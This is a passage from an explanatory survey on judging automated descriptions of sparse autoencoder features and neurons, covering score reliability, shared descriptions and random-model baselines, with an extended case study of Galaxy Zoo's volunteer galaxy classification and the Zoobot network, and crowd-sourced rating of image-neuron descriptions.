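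Researchers often use scores to choose features, so the cue would do more damage if it changed which features scored best. Jev's average score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's centred texts and 0.331 on the new ones, but the features ranked similarly on both, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Before the analysis, Chen had defined harm as the scores on centred texts correlating more strongly with the cue than with the scores on the new texts. Their correlation with the cue was weaker, at 0.51.

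The test could have missed a smaller effect on the order, because it used one scorer and 49 features, and on artificial data it detected harm only when the cue made up at least 60% of the score. The drop in the average doesn't isolate the cue's effect either, because the new texts were longer and a larger share of them were inactive. The stored scores may still help somewhat to rank features, but their level is weak evidence of how good the descriptions are.

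### One description for 101 features

Even a description that predicts a feature's activity well may fit many other features too. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often this happened in a set of 722 features that experts had described for an earlier study. The features come from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, a small research model. The experts used only 235 distinct descriptions. They gave "plural nouns" to 101 features, at 18 different places in the two models, and only 129 features had a description to themselves. (McCann's counts for the two models add up to 747 rather than 722, so the totals may be slightly off.)

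McCann measures in bits how much a description helps to identify its feature. Picking out one of N features takes log₂ N bits, or 9.50 bits for 722 features. If n_a features share description a, a reader who knows the description still needs log₂ n_a bits to find the right one. Subtracting the average of this remainder gives the information that the descriptions provide:

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\,\log_2 n_a = 9.50 - 2.85 = 6.65 \text{ bits}$$

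101 of the 722 features have the description "plural nouns", so identifying one of them takes another log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits. Multiplied by 101/722, the share of features with this description, that is 0.93 bits, a third of the total loss of 2.85 bits. A feature with its own description adds nothing. Overall, the descriptions provide 70% of the information needed to identify a feature. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely features.

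A shared description isn't always a mistake, because a model may represent the same concept in several layers. But the experts saw differences that their short descriptions left out. They wrote in their notes that some of the "plural nouns" features were active in algebra, some in scientific text or code, and some in several languages.

It is unclear how common the problem is in whole dictionaries. McCann expects machine-written descriptions to be worse but did not test any. The problem may be less common than the experts' features suggest, because many of them concern singular and plural forms. But McCann counted only descriptions with identical wording. Explainers that write full sentences will rarely repeat the same wording, but they could still give many features descriptions that mean the same thing.

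Ordinary detection scores don't reveal shared descriptions, since "plural nouns" could score well for each of the 101 features separately. McCann proposes a discrimination score, which tests whether a description separates its feature f from the k features with the most similar activity. For each similar feature g, the tester picks one text t⁺ on which f is active and g is not, and another text t⁻ on which g is active and f is not. The scorer reads only the description of f and estimates the probability J that each text activates f. The score is the share of pairs in which t⁺ gets the higher probability:

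$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} \Pr\big[\,J(t^+) > J(t^-)\,\big]$$

Suppose f is active on plural nouns in algebra and g on plural nouns in cooking. The description "plural nouns" gives the scorer no reason to prefer either text, so the score is about 0.5. With the description "plural nouns in algebra", the score should be close to 1.

McCann did not run this test, and the cost estimate looks too high. McCann estimates that using eight similar features, with four pairs for each, would cost about 32 times as much as a detection score. But those 32 pairs contain only 64 texts for each feature tested, fewer than the 100 used to calculate the detection price in the previous section, so the scorer should cost about the same. Finding the similar features and suitable texts would cost extra.

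McCann also suggests dividing each detection score by the number of features that share the description. This takes no extra effort, but if 100 features share the description "plural nouns", it would reduce a score of 0.90 to 0.009, even though the description is true.

### Good scores for a model that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether high average scores also show that a dictionary has captured something the model learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on versions of Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, that had learned nothing. For some versions, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For others, they used the weights saved before training. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each autoencoder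 and scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing.

In many cases, the features of the random models scored about as well as those of the trained ones. The trained models' lead shrank as the models grew. As a control, the researchers replaced the numbers that represent each token in a trained model with fresh noise each time the token occurred. The scores fell to near chance, so the pipeline doesn't give high scores to everything.

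A likely reason is that a random network still processes a given word consistently. An autoencoder can therefore produce features for single words, such as one for "tasks" and another for "small" in the random models. A short description makes it easy to predict when such features are active, but they reflect the text more than anything the model has computed.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models but not of the random ones. One would expect that increase if the trained models' later layers represent more abstract concepts. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. So the trained models' features were more complex, but the average score didn't reflect this.

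### Scoring the same feature again

Scores also depend on settings unrelated to the feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by describing and scoring about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changing one setting at a time. They varied the sample of activating examples, used four collections of text, switched between two explainers, and reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning.

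Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance is between features, and the second is between repeated scores for the same feature. A value of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time. A value near 0 means the scores barely distinguish features, and estimates can fall slightly below 0 by chance. The researchers treat anything under 0.5 as poor. In the table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

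| Setting changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of activating examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection and simulation scores hardly depend on wording, but they change almost completely with a new sample of examples from the same texts. For one Pythia feature, five samples led to nearly identical descriptions, yet the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Comparing the descriptions would therefore not have revealed the problem.

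Averages can hide this instability. Over the five samples, Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, but the ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as two random selections of ten from the 240 features would, which is fewer than one shared feature on average. A researcher who picks the top ten for closer study is therefore choosing largely at random. The average simulation score was itself unstable, ranging from −0.12 to 0.52.

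Some of this noise comes from the size of the tests. Van der Ben and colleagues used at most ten active and ten inactive texts per feature for detection, a tenth of the number in Paulo and colleagues' main comparisons. The small tests might also help explain why fuzzing looks so unreliable in their results when it agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study. Scores can also legitimately differ between collections of text, since a feature for computer code will do badly on Wikipedia. But the top ten features also did not match between two collections of general web text, where specialization is a less likely reason.

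The results make it hard to compare dictionaries across papers. The design of the autoencoder accounted for 3% or less of the variation in scores, except for detection on Apertus, where both 11% and 15% appear in the paper. The other settings together accounted for far more. If two papers use different texts or samples, a difference between their scores may not be due to their autoencoders at all.

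### Predicting activity and predicting effect

Even a stable score measures only how well a description predicts when a feature or neuron is active, not what the model uses it for. An early study, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of GPT-4's best descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons on both counts. All had simulation scores of at least 0.8. The neurons were active on only 64% of the test sentences that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the sentences on which the neurons were active. One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Among these 300 descriptions, those with higher scores did not have fewer errors.

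The original scores missed these errors because they used only ten texts per neuron, five that strongly activated it and five chosen at random. Random texts rarely reveal that a description is too broad. Suppose a neuron is described as "the years 2000 and 2001" but is active only on "2000". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts contains it and exposes the mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

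To test for an effect, the researchers changed neurons' activity while the model completed a sentence. The model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers replaced the values of some neurons with the values those neurons had when the sentence said 2000 instead. If the neurons represent the year, the model should now answer 2001.

They ran tests like this for numbers, verbs, times and places. In most of them, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, though numbers were a partial exception. Neurons whose recorded activity matched the concept had a much larger effect. So the concepts were present in the neurons, but the descriptions were a poor guide to which ones.

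*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports a similar gap for sparse autoencoders, between how interpretable their features are and how well those features can steer a model's output. According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), researchers still have to find the right steering strength for each feature by experiment. Properties of the autoencoder's dictionary of features predict that strength only partly, with an absolute rank correlation of at most 0.55.

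Activity and effect do agree in some cases. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), researchers tested a driving model by editing images to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, or to turn a green light red. The features that responded most to an edit also tended to change the car's braking in the expected direction when the researchers turned them up. The comparison covered only the most responsive features, so it doesn't show how often activity and effect agree across a dictionary.

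### What to publish with a score

Each of these problems has a check that researchers could report next to the score.

| Check | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Score of the best rule that ignores the description, on the same texts | The texts or marks give away the answer |
| Score with shuffled descriptions | The scorer isn't using the description |
| Scores from several samples of examples | The ranking of features is mostly noise |
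| Score for an autoencoder trained on a randomized model | The features reflect the text more than what the model learned |
| Discrimination score, or the number of features sharing each description | The description fits many features |
| Change in output when the feature is turned up or switched off | The description predicts activity but not effect |

Chen would count a score as evidence only if it beats the best rule that ignores the descriptions, and if shuffling the descriptions lowers it to that rule's level or below. Chen also recommends cutting texts at random positions. When researchers recompute a feature's activity on these texts, the software has to put a special start marker before each one, because GPT-2's activity is abnormal on the first token it reads. Adding the marker raised the median correlation between Chen's recomputed activity and Neuronpedia's values from 0.08 to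 0.98.

van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to name the text collection and the explainer, to state how many examples they used and how they chose them, and to report how many samples they drew. They also propose two minimum standards for stability. The intraclass correlation should be at least 0.5, and the overlap between lists of top features should be at least twice what chance would produce. None of the measures they tested reached 0.5 when the sample of examples or the collection of texts changed.

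Most of these checks are cheap to run on a sample of features. The description-free rules need no language model. At the detection price in the previous section, scoring 1,000 features on five samples of examples, with both real and shuffled descriptions, would cost about $60. The randomized baseline costs more because it requires training another autoencoder. Testing a sample can show how far to trust a pipeline, but not which untested descriptions are wrong. Before relying on a particular description, a reviewer would need to test that feature on new texts and measure how changing its activity affects the output.

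## Galaxy Zoo: a crowd of volunteers, then a model trained on their votes

By 2007 the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which photographed about a quarter of the sky, had images of nearly a million galaxies. Astronomers wanted to sort them by shape, mainly into spirals, which are rotating discs with arms, and ellipticals, which are smooth and rounded. Software couldn't yet do this reliably. Many researchers sorted by colour instead, because most spirals are blue and most ellipticals are red, but that method misclassifies red spirals and blue ellipticals.

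Kevin Schawinski, a graduate student at Oxford, wanted to study those exceptions. According to the *Galaxy Zoo* section of *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, he sorted 50,000 galaxies by eye in seven 12-hour days, or about one every six seconds. At that speed, the whole survey would have taken him about 125 such days, and one verdict per galaxy would not show which verdicts were wrong. Schawinski and another astronomer, Chris Lintott, set up a website where many volunteers would judge each galaxy.

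### From clicks to a catalogue

Galaxy Zoo opened in July 2007. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues counted more than 40 million classifications by about 100,000 people in *Galaxy Zoo* (2008). The 893,212 objects received an average of 38 classifications each. Newcomers read a short tutorial and had to sort most of 15 test galaxies correctly. They then saw one random galaxy at a time and chose among six buttons: elliptical, clockwise spiral, anticlockwise spiral, other spiral (such as one seen edge-on), merger, and "star or don't know".

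The researchers first removed votes that looked fake. They discarded all votes from 36 users who had each classified at least two galaxies more than five times, which almost never happens by chance when images are chosen at random. When other users voted twice on the same galaxy, the researchers counted only the first vote. These steps removed about 4% of the data.

Some later volunteers skipped ahead by answering "artifact", an option meant for faulty images, which ended the questions and brought up the next galaxy. Walmsley, Lintott and colleagues (2021), in *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS*, found that 1.1% of volunteers in two campaigns gave this answer for more than half of their galaxies. The researchers discarded these volunteers' votes, which made up 11% of the total. Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues (2025), in *Galaxy Zoo*, found no such behaviour in a campaign where "artifact" led to further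 questions and so saved no time.

After cleaning the 2007 votes, the researchers gave more weight to volunteers who tended to agree with the others. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, and two formulas then alternate until the weights settle:

$$h_i(j) = A \sum_{k \text{ chose } j} w_k \qquad\qquad w_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_i h_i(\text{the type } k \text{ chose})$$

The first adds up the weights of all volunteers who chose type j for galaxy i, with A set so that the average weight stays at 1. The second gives volunteer k the average support for their choices over the N_k galaxies they classified. Weighting almost never moved a galaxy from one type to another, but it raised the number of ellipticals with at least 80% of the vote from 184,743 to 219,326. That isn't necessarily an improvement, because the method gives more weight to volunteers who agree with the majority, even when the majority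 is wrong.

Galaxies with at least 80% agreement formed the "clean" sample. With all spirals counted as one type, it had about 319,000 objects, or 36% of the total. A stricter sample, with 95% agreement, had only 7% of the total. Galaxies below the threshold stayed unclassified, although their vote shares were still usable. One threshold doesn't suit every type of galaxy. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2010), in *Galaxy Zoo 1*, cite a study of merging galaxies in which every galaxy with at least 40% of its votes for "merger" turned out to be one. They therefore published the vote shares for every object.

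### Comparison with experts

Schawinski and other astronomers had already searched 48,023 of the brighter galaxies for ellipticals and found 15,729. Of these, 10,868 were in Galaxy Zoo's clean sample, and the volunteers had called all but ten of them elliptical. But the clean sample included only 69% of the ellipticals the experts had found. About 90% of the experts' ellipticals had a majority of votes for that type, so most of the missing galaxies had been classified correctly but fell short of the 80% the clean sample required.

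The volunteers also called another 1,676 of these galaxies elliptical, so reliability was 87%. The two groups used different definitions. The experts wanted a very pure set of ellipticals, so they left out galaxies with a visible disc, but the volunteers had not been told to do this. In a smaller catalogue by three experts, with finer categories, 92% of the volunteers' clean ellipticals were ellipticals or lenticulars, which are discs without arms. Among those with 95% agreement, 99% were.

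The volunteers were sometimes right where an expert was wrong. One astronomer had recorded which way the arms of 2,834 spiral galaxies wind, and the volunteers agreed in 99.6% of the cases that could be compared. Lintott and colleagues rechecked the ten disagreements and found that the astronomer's catalogue was wrong in all of them.

### Why more votes don't remove a shared bias

Volunteers might have learned that spirals tend to be blue and let colour influence their judgement. To test this, starting in November 2007, the researchers added black-and-white and mirror-image versions of 91,303 images to the site. The table shows the average share of votes for each type.

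| Type | Original images | Black-and-white | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptical | 53.8% | 56.0% | 55.0% |
| Spiral, all kinds | 32.4% | 29.0% | 30.1% |

The share of spiral votes fell by 3.4 percentage points when volunteers saw the images without colour, and by 2.3 points when they saw them mirrored. Mirroring shouldn't make a spiral look elliptical, so the volunteers had apparently become more cautious during the test, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. Comparing the two altered versions leaves only 1.1 points for the effect of colour, about a third of what the researchers would have estimated without the mirrored images.

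The mirrored images also explained an excess of anticlockwise spirals, which made up 52% of the clean spirals with a clear direction. Volunteers favoured anticlockwise in the mirrored images too, whereas a real excess would have appeared as a clockwise one. *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding* (2016) also concludes that the cause is almost certainly human. Showing each image mirrored half the time cancels the effect.

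No number of extra votes would have cancelled it. Suppose that v̄ is the share of n volunteers who give an answer, and θ is the share who would give it if they could see the galaxy perfectly. If b is the bias that all volunteers share, and σ² is the variance of a single vote, the expected squared error is:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar v - \theta)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The second term comes from individual slips and shrinks as votes accumulate. The first doesn't depend on n at all.

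The most important bias that Galaxy Zoo volunteers share is that they tend to mistake distant spirals for ellipticals, because the spirals look small and faint and their arms blur. Suppose 90% of volunteers would call such a spiral elliptical. With five votes, there is a 92% chance that at least four-fifths of them are wrong. With 38 votes, the chance is 97%. More votes therefore make the mistake more likely to end up in the clean sample.

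Experts looking at the same image would be misled too, so comparing volunteers with experts can't reveal this bias. The researchers used a statistical correction instead. They grouped galaxies by true brightness, physical size and distance. For each brightness and size, they took the ratio of ellipticals to spirals in the nearest group with at least 30 galaxies as correct. The correction for a more distant group is

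$$C = \log_{10}\frac{(n_{el}/n_{sp})_{\text{raw}}}{(n_{el}/n_{sp})_{\text{near}}}$$

and each galaxy's own ratio of elliptical to spiral votes is divided by 10^C. Suppose similar galaxies have one elliptical per spiral nearby but four per spiral far away. A distant galaxy with twice as many elliptical votes as spiral votes then has its ratio of 2 divided by 4. The result is 0.5, and the galaxy counts as a spiral.

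The method assumes that galaxies of the same size and brightness have the same mix of shapes at every distance. Since light from distant galaxies left them long ago, it also assumes that the mix hasn't changed over that time. The correction needs a measured distance, which 88% of the objects had by 2010. It is more trustworthy for large groups than for single galaxies. If each galaxy gets the type with the most votes, about 6% of galaxies belong to groups in which the correction changes the type of more than half the members.

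### A network trained on the votes

A second project, Galaxy Zoo 2, asked finer questions, such as whether a galaxy has a bar across its centre. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (Willett, Lintott and colleagues, 2013) reports more than 16 million classifications of 304,122 galaxies, collected over 14 months. The next large set was about 314,000 galaxies from the Dark Energy Camera Legacy Survey (DECaLS). Collecting 40 classifications of each galaxy would have required 12.5 million in total and taken around eight years. Walmsley and colleagues instead collected 7.5 million, with at least 30 for each of about 140,000 galaxies and about five for each of the others. A neural network, an early version of the model now called Zoobot, then classified all the galaxies in the set.

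The network predicts the share of volunteers who would give each answer. In the simplest version, if k of N volunteers chose an answer and the network predicts a share f, training maximizes

$$k \log f + (N-k)\log(1-f)$$

This is highest when f equals k/N. Four votes out of five and 32 out of 40 both move the prediction towards 0.8, but the second has eight times the weight. The network can therefore learn from galaxies with few votes without treating those votes as certain. The DECaLS version predicts a range of plausible shares instead of a single one.

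The headline accuracy of about 99% applies only to galaxies on which at least 80% of the volunteers agreed. The table compares these galaxies with all test galaxies for which the question was relevant.

| Question | Accuracy, all galaxies | Accuracy, 80% agreement | Galaxies with 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth or featured? | 93.5% | 99.97% | 31% |
| Disc seen edge-on? | 98.7% | 99.8% | 92% |
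| Merging or disturbed? | 88.0% | 99.9% | 27% |
| Bar: strong, weak or none? | 81.9% | 99.5% | 19% |
| How many spiral arms? | 77.4% | 98.6% | 33% |

Part of the gap comes from the volunteers, since a galaxy with a 55% majority might have had a different majority if 40 other people had voted. To separate the network's errors from this noise, the researchers used 387 galaxies they had uploaded more than once by mistake, so each had over 75 votes. Measured against those votes, the network's predictions were about as accurate as the votes of ten volunteers.

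The network's accuracy is measured by its agreement with volunteers, so it also learns their shared biases and depends on how well the questions work. When volunteers could answer only "yes" or "no", a majority voted for a bar in only 120 (55%) of 220 galaxies in which experts had found one. After the team changed the answers to "strong", "weak" and "no", a majority did so in 184 (84%). The network learned from the new question, so it could estimate answers to it for galaxies that volunteers had seen only with the old one.

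### Choosing which images people see

Galaxies that are easy to classify don't need 40 votes each. In *Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks* (2018), researchers replayed Galaxy Zoo 2 votes through a system that updates the probability of each type after every vote and retires the image once one type is probable enough. For the opening question alone, the system was nearly five times faster than the original project and 96% accurate. Dividing the same number of votes evenly, ten per galaxy, would have given less than 90% accuracy.

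Active learning goes further and chooses images for their value in training the network. Walmsley, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Galaxy Zoo*, make several versions of a network by randomly switching off some of its neurons, then compare their predictions:

$$I = H\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t\Big] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H[p_t]$$

Here p_t is the prediction of version t, T is the number of versions, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose two versions both predict a 50% chance that a volunteer answers "featured". The average prediction and each version's prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so I is 0. The galaxy is probably ambiguous, and votes on it would teach the network little. If one version predicts 95% and the other 5%, the average is again 50%, but each version's entropy is only 0.29 bits, so I is 0.71. The system sends volunteers the galaxies with the highest I, where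 the versions confidently disagree.

In a simulation using past votes, the network reached the same error on the smooth-or-featured question with 256 new galaxies chosen this way as with 640 chosen at random. For the question about bars, it needed 1,280 instead of 2,048. The advantage disappeared once the network had about 3,000 galaxies for the easier smooth-or-featured question or 6,000 for bars.

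The benefit in real use is less clear. The DECaLS project switched to active learning in June 2019. In each round, the team ranked about 33,000 random galaxies and sent the top 1,000 to volunteers, 6,939 in all. Walmsley and colleagues later wrote that they had no clear measurement of whether this improved the network. Some of the highest-ranked galaxies seemed too unusual for the network to learn from, and the selection made the volunteers' sample harder to use for statistics.

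Early retirement had a more measurable benefit in Galaxy Zoo: Cosmic Dawn, which ran from October 2022 to May 2023 on very deep images from the Subaru telescope in Hawaii. Volunteers gave at least 40 votes to each of the first 16,671 images. For the next 30,676, Pearson and colleagues retired an image once Zoobot predicted with 90% confidence that fewer than 20% of volunteers would see any features in it. They retrained Zoobot every week on the new votes. They retired 78% of these images early, including 528 that no volunteer had seen. The average fell to 14 votes per image, which saved about 800,000 classifications.

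The rule also hid some of the rarest objects. The team was looking for gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs. A lens can be a smooth galaxy, and Zoobot hadn't learned to recognize lenses. So after the main run, the researchers showed users of a phone app 22,587 images that lacked a full set of votes and asked only whether each contained a lens.

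Experts kept 57 of the project's lens candidates, although they gave 27 of them the lowest grade. The app was the only source for 21 of the 57. Without it, the search would have been at most 63% complete, because there may also be lenses that no method found. The discussion forum, where volunteers also post objects that fit none of the questions, was the only source for another 11 candidates.

### From Sloan to Euclid and Rubin

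The European space telescope Euclid should eventually provide detailed images of about 100 million galaxies. At 40 votes per galaxy, classifying them all would take 4 billion votes, a hundred times as many as the first Galaxy Zoo collected. Volunteers now mainly produce training data. For the first catalogue, described in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million annotations of 114,000 galaxies from 9,976 volunteers. Most galaxies received only five votes, because the team expected Zoobot to learn more from many different galaxies than from many votes on a few. To test the results, the team collected 25 votes each for another 3,500 galaxies.

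A companion paper, *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (2025), reports that Zoobot had already learned from 820,000 images and over 100 million votes in earlier Galaxy Zoo projects. The team kept that network fixed and trained only a final layer on the Euclid votes. Where volunteers strongly agreed, the adapted model was at least 95% accurate on every question. Its predicted vote shares were typically within 10 percentage points of the volunteers' actual shares, with errors of 4 points for edge-on discs and 17 for two-armed spirals. The catalogue was ready in weeks, whereas earlier ones had taken 3.5 to 5 years.

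Researchers are already using these results. *Euclid* (2026), a September study of galaxies in clusters, uses the catalogue, and *The detectability of bars at high redshift* (2026) applies Zoobot to simulated galaxies made to look like Euclid images. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile has an even larger task, with an estimated 20 billion galaxies in its main survey, according to Butterworth and Spindler's *The effects of image augmentations when training machine learning models in astronomy* (2026). Pearson and colleagues offer the Cosmic Dawn votes as training data for Rubin because the Subaru images resemble those Rubin will take.

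New surveys need their own votes because a vote describes an image, and the same galaxy can look different through another telescope. Volunteers classified 33,124 galaxies in both the Sloan images and the deeper DECaLS ones. For galaxies that were ambiguous in the Sloan images, the share of "featured" votes typically rose by 13 percentage points, because the deeper images showed faint arms and bars. A network trained only on the Sloan votes would have learned to call many of these galaxies smooth. Rotating or cropping the old images for more training examples wouldn't reveal arms that were too faint to see in them, and Butterworth and Spindler found that such variations help less as the training set grows.

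Zoobot did worse on the deep Cosmic Dawn images than in earlier projects, even after training on them. Its average error was under 10 percentage points for only 19 of 44 possible answers, whereas typical errors in earlier projects were about 10 points. Some of the error came from questions that few volunteers had reached. When Pearson and colleagues counted only galaxies with at least five votes on a question, the error fell to about 12 points or less for nearly every answer. Zoobot's predictions about edge-on discs and bright clumps were still worse for more distant galaxies.

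Of the 380,111 galaxies in the first Euclid catalogue, 184,395 are smaller and fainter than any the team showed to volunteers. Walmsley and colleagues looked at examples and thought that Zoobot did about as well on these galaxies as on the others, but they have no votes to check this against and give no accuracy figure. They mark these galaxies in a separate column so that other astronomers can leave them out.

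## People reviewing feature descriptions: paid raters and a panel of experts

Galaxy Zoo's volunteers classified the galaxies themselves, but in interpretability people more often check descriptions written by a program. Generating descriptions takes little effort, so the checkers' time is the scarce resource. One team tried to use that time better by paying crowd raters to judge descriptions of neurons in image models. Another team asked three interpretability researchers to sort a dictionary of 16,384 language-model features.

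### Why the strongest examples aren't enough

The usual crowd test shows raters the images on which a neuron is most active and asks whether the description fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that the resulting score amounts to

$$\frac{\sum_i B_i\,c_i}{\sum_i B_i}$$

Here B_i is 1 if image i is among the most strongly activating and 0 if it isn't, and c_i is 1 if the image shows the concept in the description. Images with B_i = 0 drop out of both sums, so the score measures completeness, the share of strongly activating images that the description covers. Raters never see images on which the neuron is inactive, so the test doesn't penalize a description that is too broad, such as "animal" for a neuron that is active only on lizards. The test also leaves out the neuron's weaker activity.

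Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used the same correlation as simulation scoring, but compared the neuron's activity with the presence of the concept over a whole set of N images:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde a_i\,\tilde c_i$$

In this formula, ã_i is the neuron's activity on image i, minus its average and divided by its standard deviation, and c̃_i is the presence of the concept in that image, standardized the same way. A computer can supply the activity, but people have to say whether the concept is present. The set had 50,000 photographs and each rating cost 0.4 cents, so three ratings per photograph would cost $600 for a single description.

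A small random sample would be cheaper but would rarely contain the concept. The photographs show 1,000 kinds of object, with 50 images of each. A random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of including no image of a given kind, in which case it can't be used to estimate the correlation.

### Choosing images with importance sampling

Importance sampling draws informative images more often and then corrects for doing so. Let p_i = 1/N be the chance of drawing image i in a purely random draw, and q_i the chance that the method gives it. The estimate from a sample S of n images is

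$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{p_i}{q_i}\,\tilde a_i\,\tilde c_i$$

An image that is 100 times as likely to be sampled counts for a hundredth as much, so the estimate isn't biased towards the images sampled most often. The researchers use the same weights to estimate the average and standard deviation of the ratings.

The estimate needs fewest images when q_i is proportional to the size of ã_i c̃_i. If all these products were positive, every term in the sum would then equal ρ, and one image would be enough. But c̃_i depends on answers that the raters haven't given yet. Oikarinen and colleagues replaced it with a guess, g̃_i, from SigLIP, a model that judges how well a picture matches a phrase:

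$$q_i \propto |\,\tilde a_i\,\tilde g_i + \epsilon\,|$$

The small constant ε keeps each image's chance of being selected above zero. Raters mostly see images that strongly activate the neuron and in which SigLIP detects the concept. Images with only one of these properties also appear more often than in a random sample, and they can show that a description is too narrow or too broad.

The researchers tested the method on neurons of ResNet-50, an image classifier, using photographs with known labels. They also ran a small test with five neurons on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. In both tests, importance sampling needed about 30 times fewer images than random sampling to reach the same error. In the version of *Beyond Top Activations* published in 2026, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues put the reduction at about 13 times.

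Importance sampling saves the most on concepts that SigLIP recognizes well, which a model could nearly have rated without people. The appendix to *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) compares importance sampling with random sampling, using 180 images per neuron. For the 1,059 neurons whose concepts SigLIP recognized almost perfectly, the average error in the correlation was 9% with importance sampling and 68% with random sampling. For the 217 neurons whose concepts it recognized little better than chance, the average error was about 27% with either method.

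### Combining unreliable answers

The Mechanical Turk raters gave the wrong answer 13% of the time. If 50 of 50,000 images showed a lizard, raters with that error rate would give about 44 correct yes answers and 6,500 wrong ones. The researchers accepted only raters in the United States with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Each task showed 15 images, paid five cents and took about 15 seconds.

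To combine the ratings, Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule. If k of m raters see the concept, η is their error rate and π is the probability of the concept before anyone has answered, the probability afterwards is

$$P = \frac{\pi\,(1-\eta)^k\,\eta^{m-k}}{\pi\,(1-\eta)^k\,\eta^{m-k} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^k\,(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

If two raters both say yes, a starting probability of 50% rises to 98%, but a starting probability of 1% rises only to 31%, because two mistakes are still more likely than the rare concept being present. If the raters disagree, their answers cancel out and the starting probability doesn't change. The researchers either gave every image the same low starting probability or used SigLIP's guess. Using SigLIP's guess makes the result a mixture of human and machine judgement.

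In an earlier version of the paper, the method with SigLIP's guess needed about a fifth as many ratings as simpler ways of combining them. The published version puts this at about a third. With importance sampling as well, the estimated saving was 150-fold in the earlier version and 40-fold in the published one.

The formula assumes that raters err independently, so extra ratings can't correct a mistake that most raters share, as with distant spirals in Galaxy Zoo. The researchers also tried a version that let some images be harder than others, but it did slightly worse. They suggest that even nine ratings may be too few to tell how hard an image is.

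### Which descriptions won

The main study compared five methods of describing neurons, using 100 random neurons from each of two image models. The 2025 version used 180 ratings for each of the 1,000 descriptions and cost $720. The published version used 540 ratings per description, at $2.16 per description. Despite the extra ratings, its expected error in each correlation was 20% to 25%, compared with 12% to 16% in the 2025 version, so the earlier error estimates seem too optimistic.

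The table gives the published correlations, averaged over the two models.

| Method | Same starting probability for all images | SigLIP's guess as starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.114 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| INVERT | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.085 | 0.104 |
| MAIA | 0.072 | 0.112 |

Linear Explanations came first in both columns. It selects concepts from a fixed list to fit the neuron's whole range of activity, though this study limited it to one concept per neuron. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, which use language models to write free-text descriptions, did worse. Oikarinen and colleagues think these methods concentrate on the strongest examples and so produce descriptions that are too specific, a problem Paulo and colleagues also found in language models. MAIA ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the result doesn't show how current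 models would do.

The size of the lead is less certain. Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to choose its concepts, so using SigLIP's guesses in the scoring may favour it. Without those guesses, its lead over CLIP-Dissect shrinks from 45% to 17% and is no longer statistically significant in either image model. A separate test supports the ranking. When the researchers used the descriptions to find neurons that could recognize new kinds of images, the neurons chosen with Linear Explanations worked best, though only narrowly on one of the three image sets.

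All the correlations are low, which suggests that one concept is not enough to describe most of these neurons well. In an automatic test on ResNet-50, Linear Explanations' score rose from 0.24 to 0.38 when it could combine several concepts, but raters would have to judge every concept in the combination.

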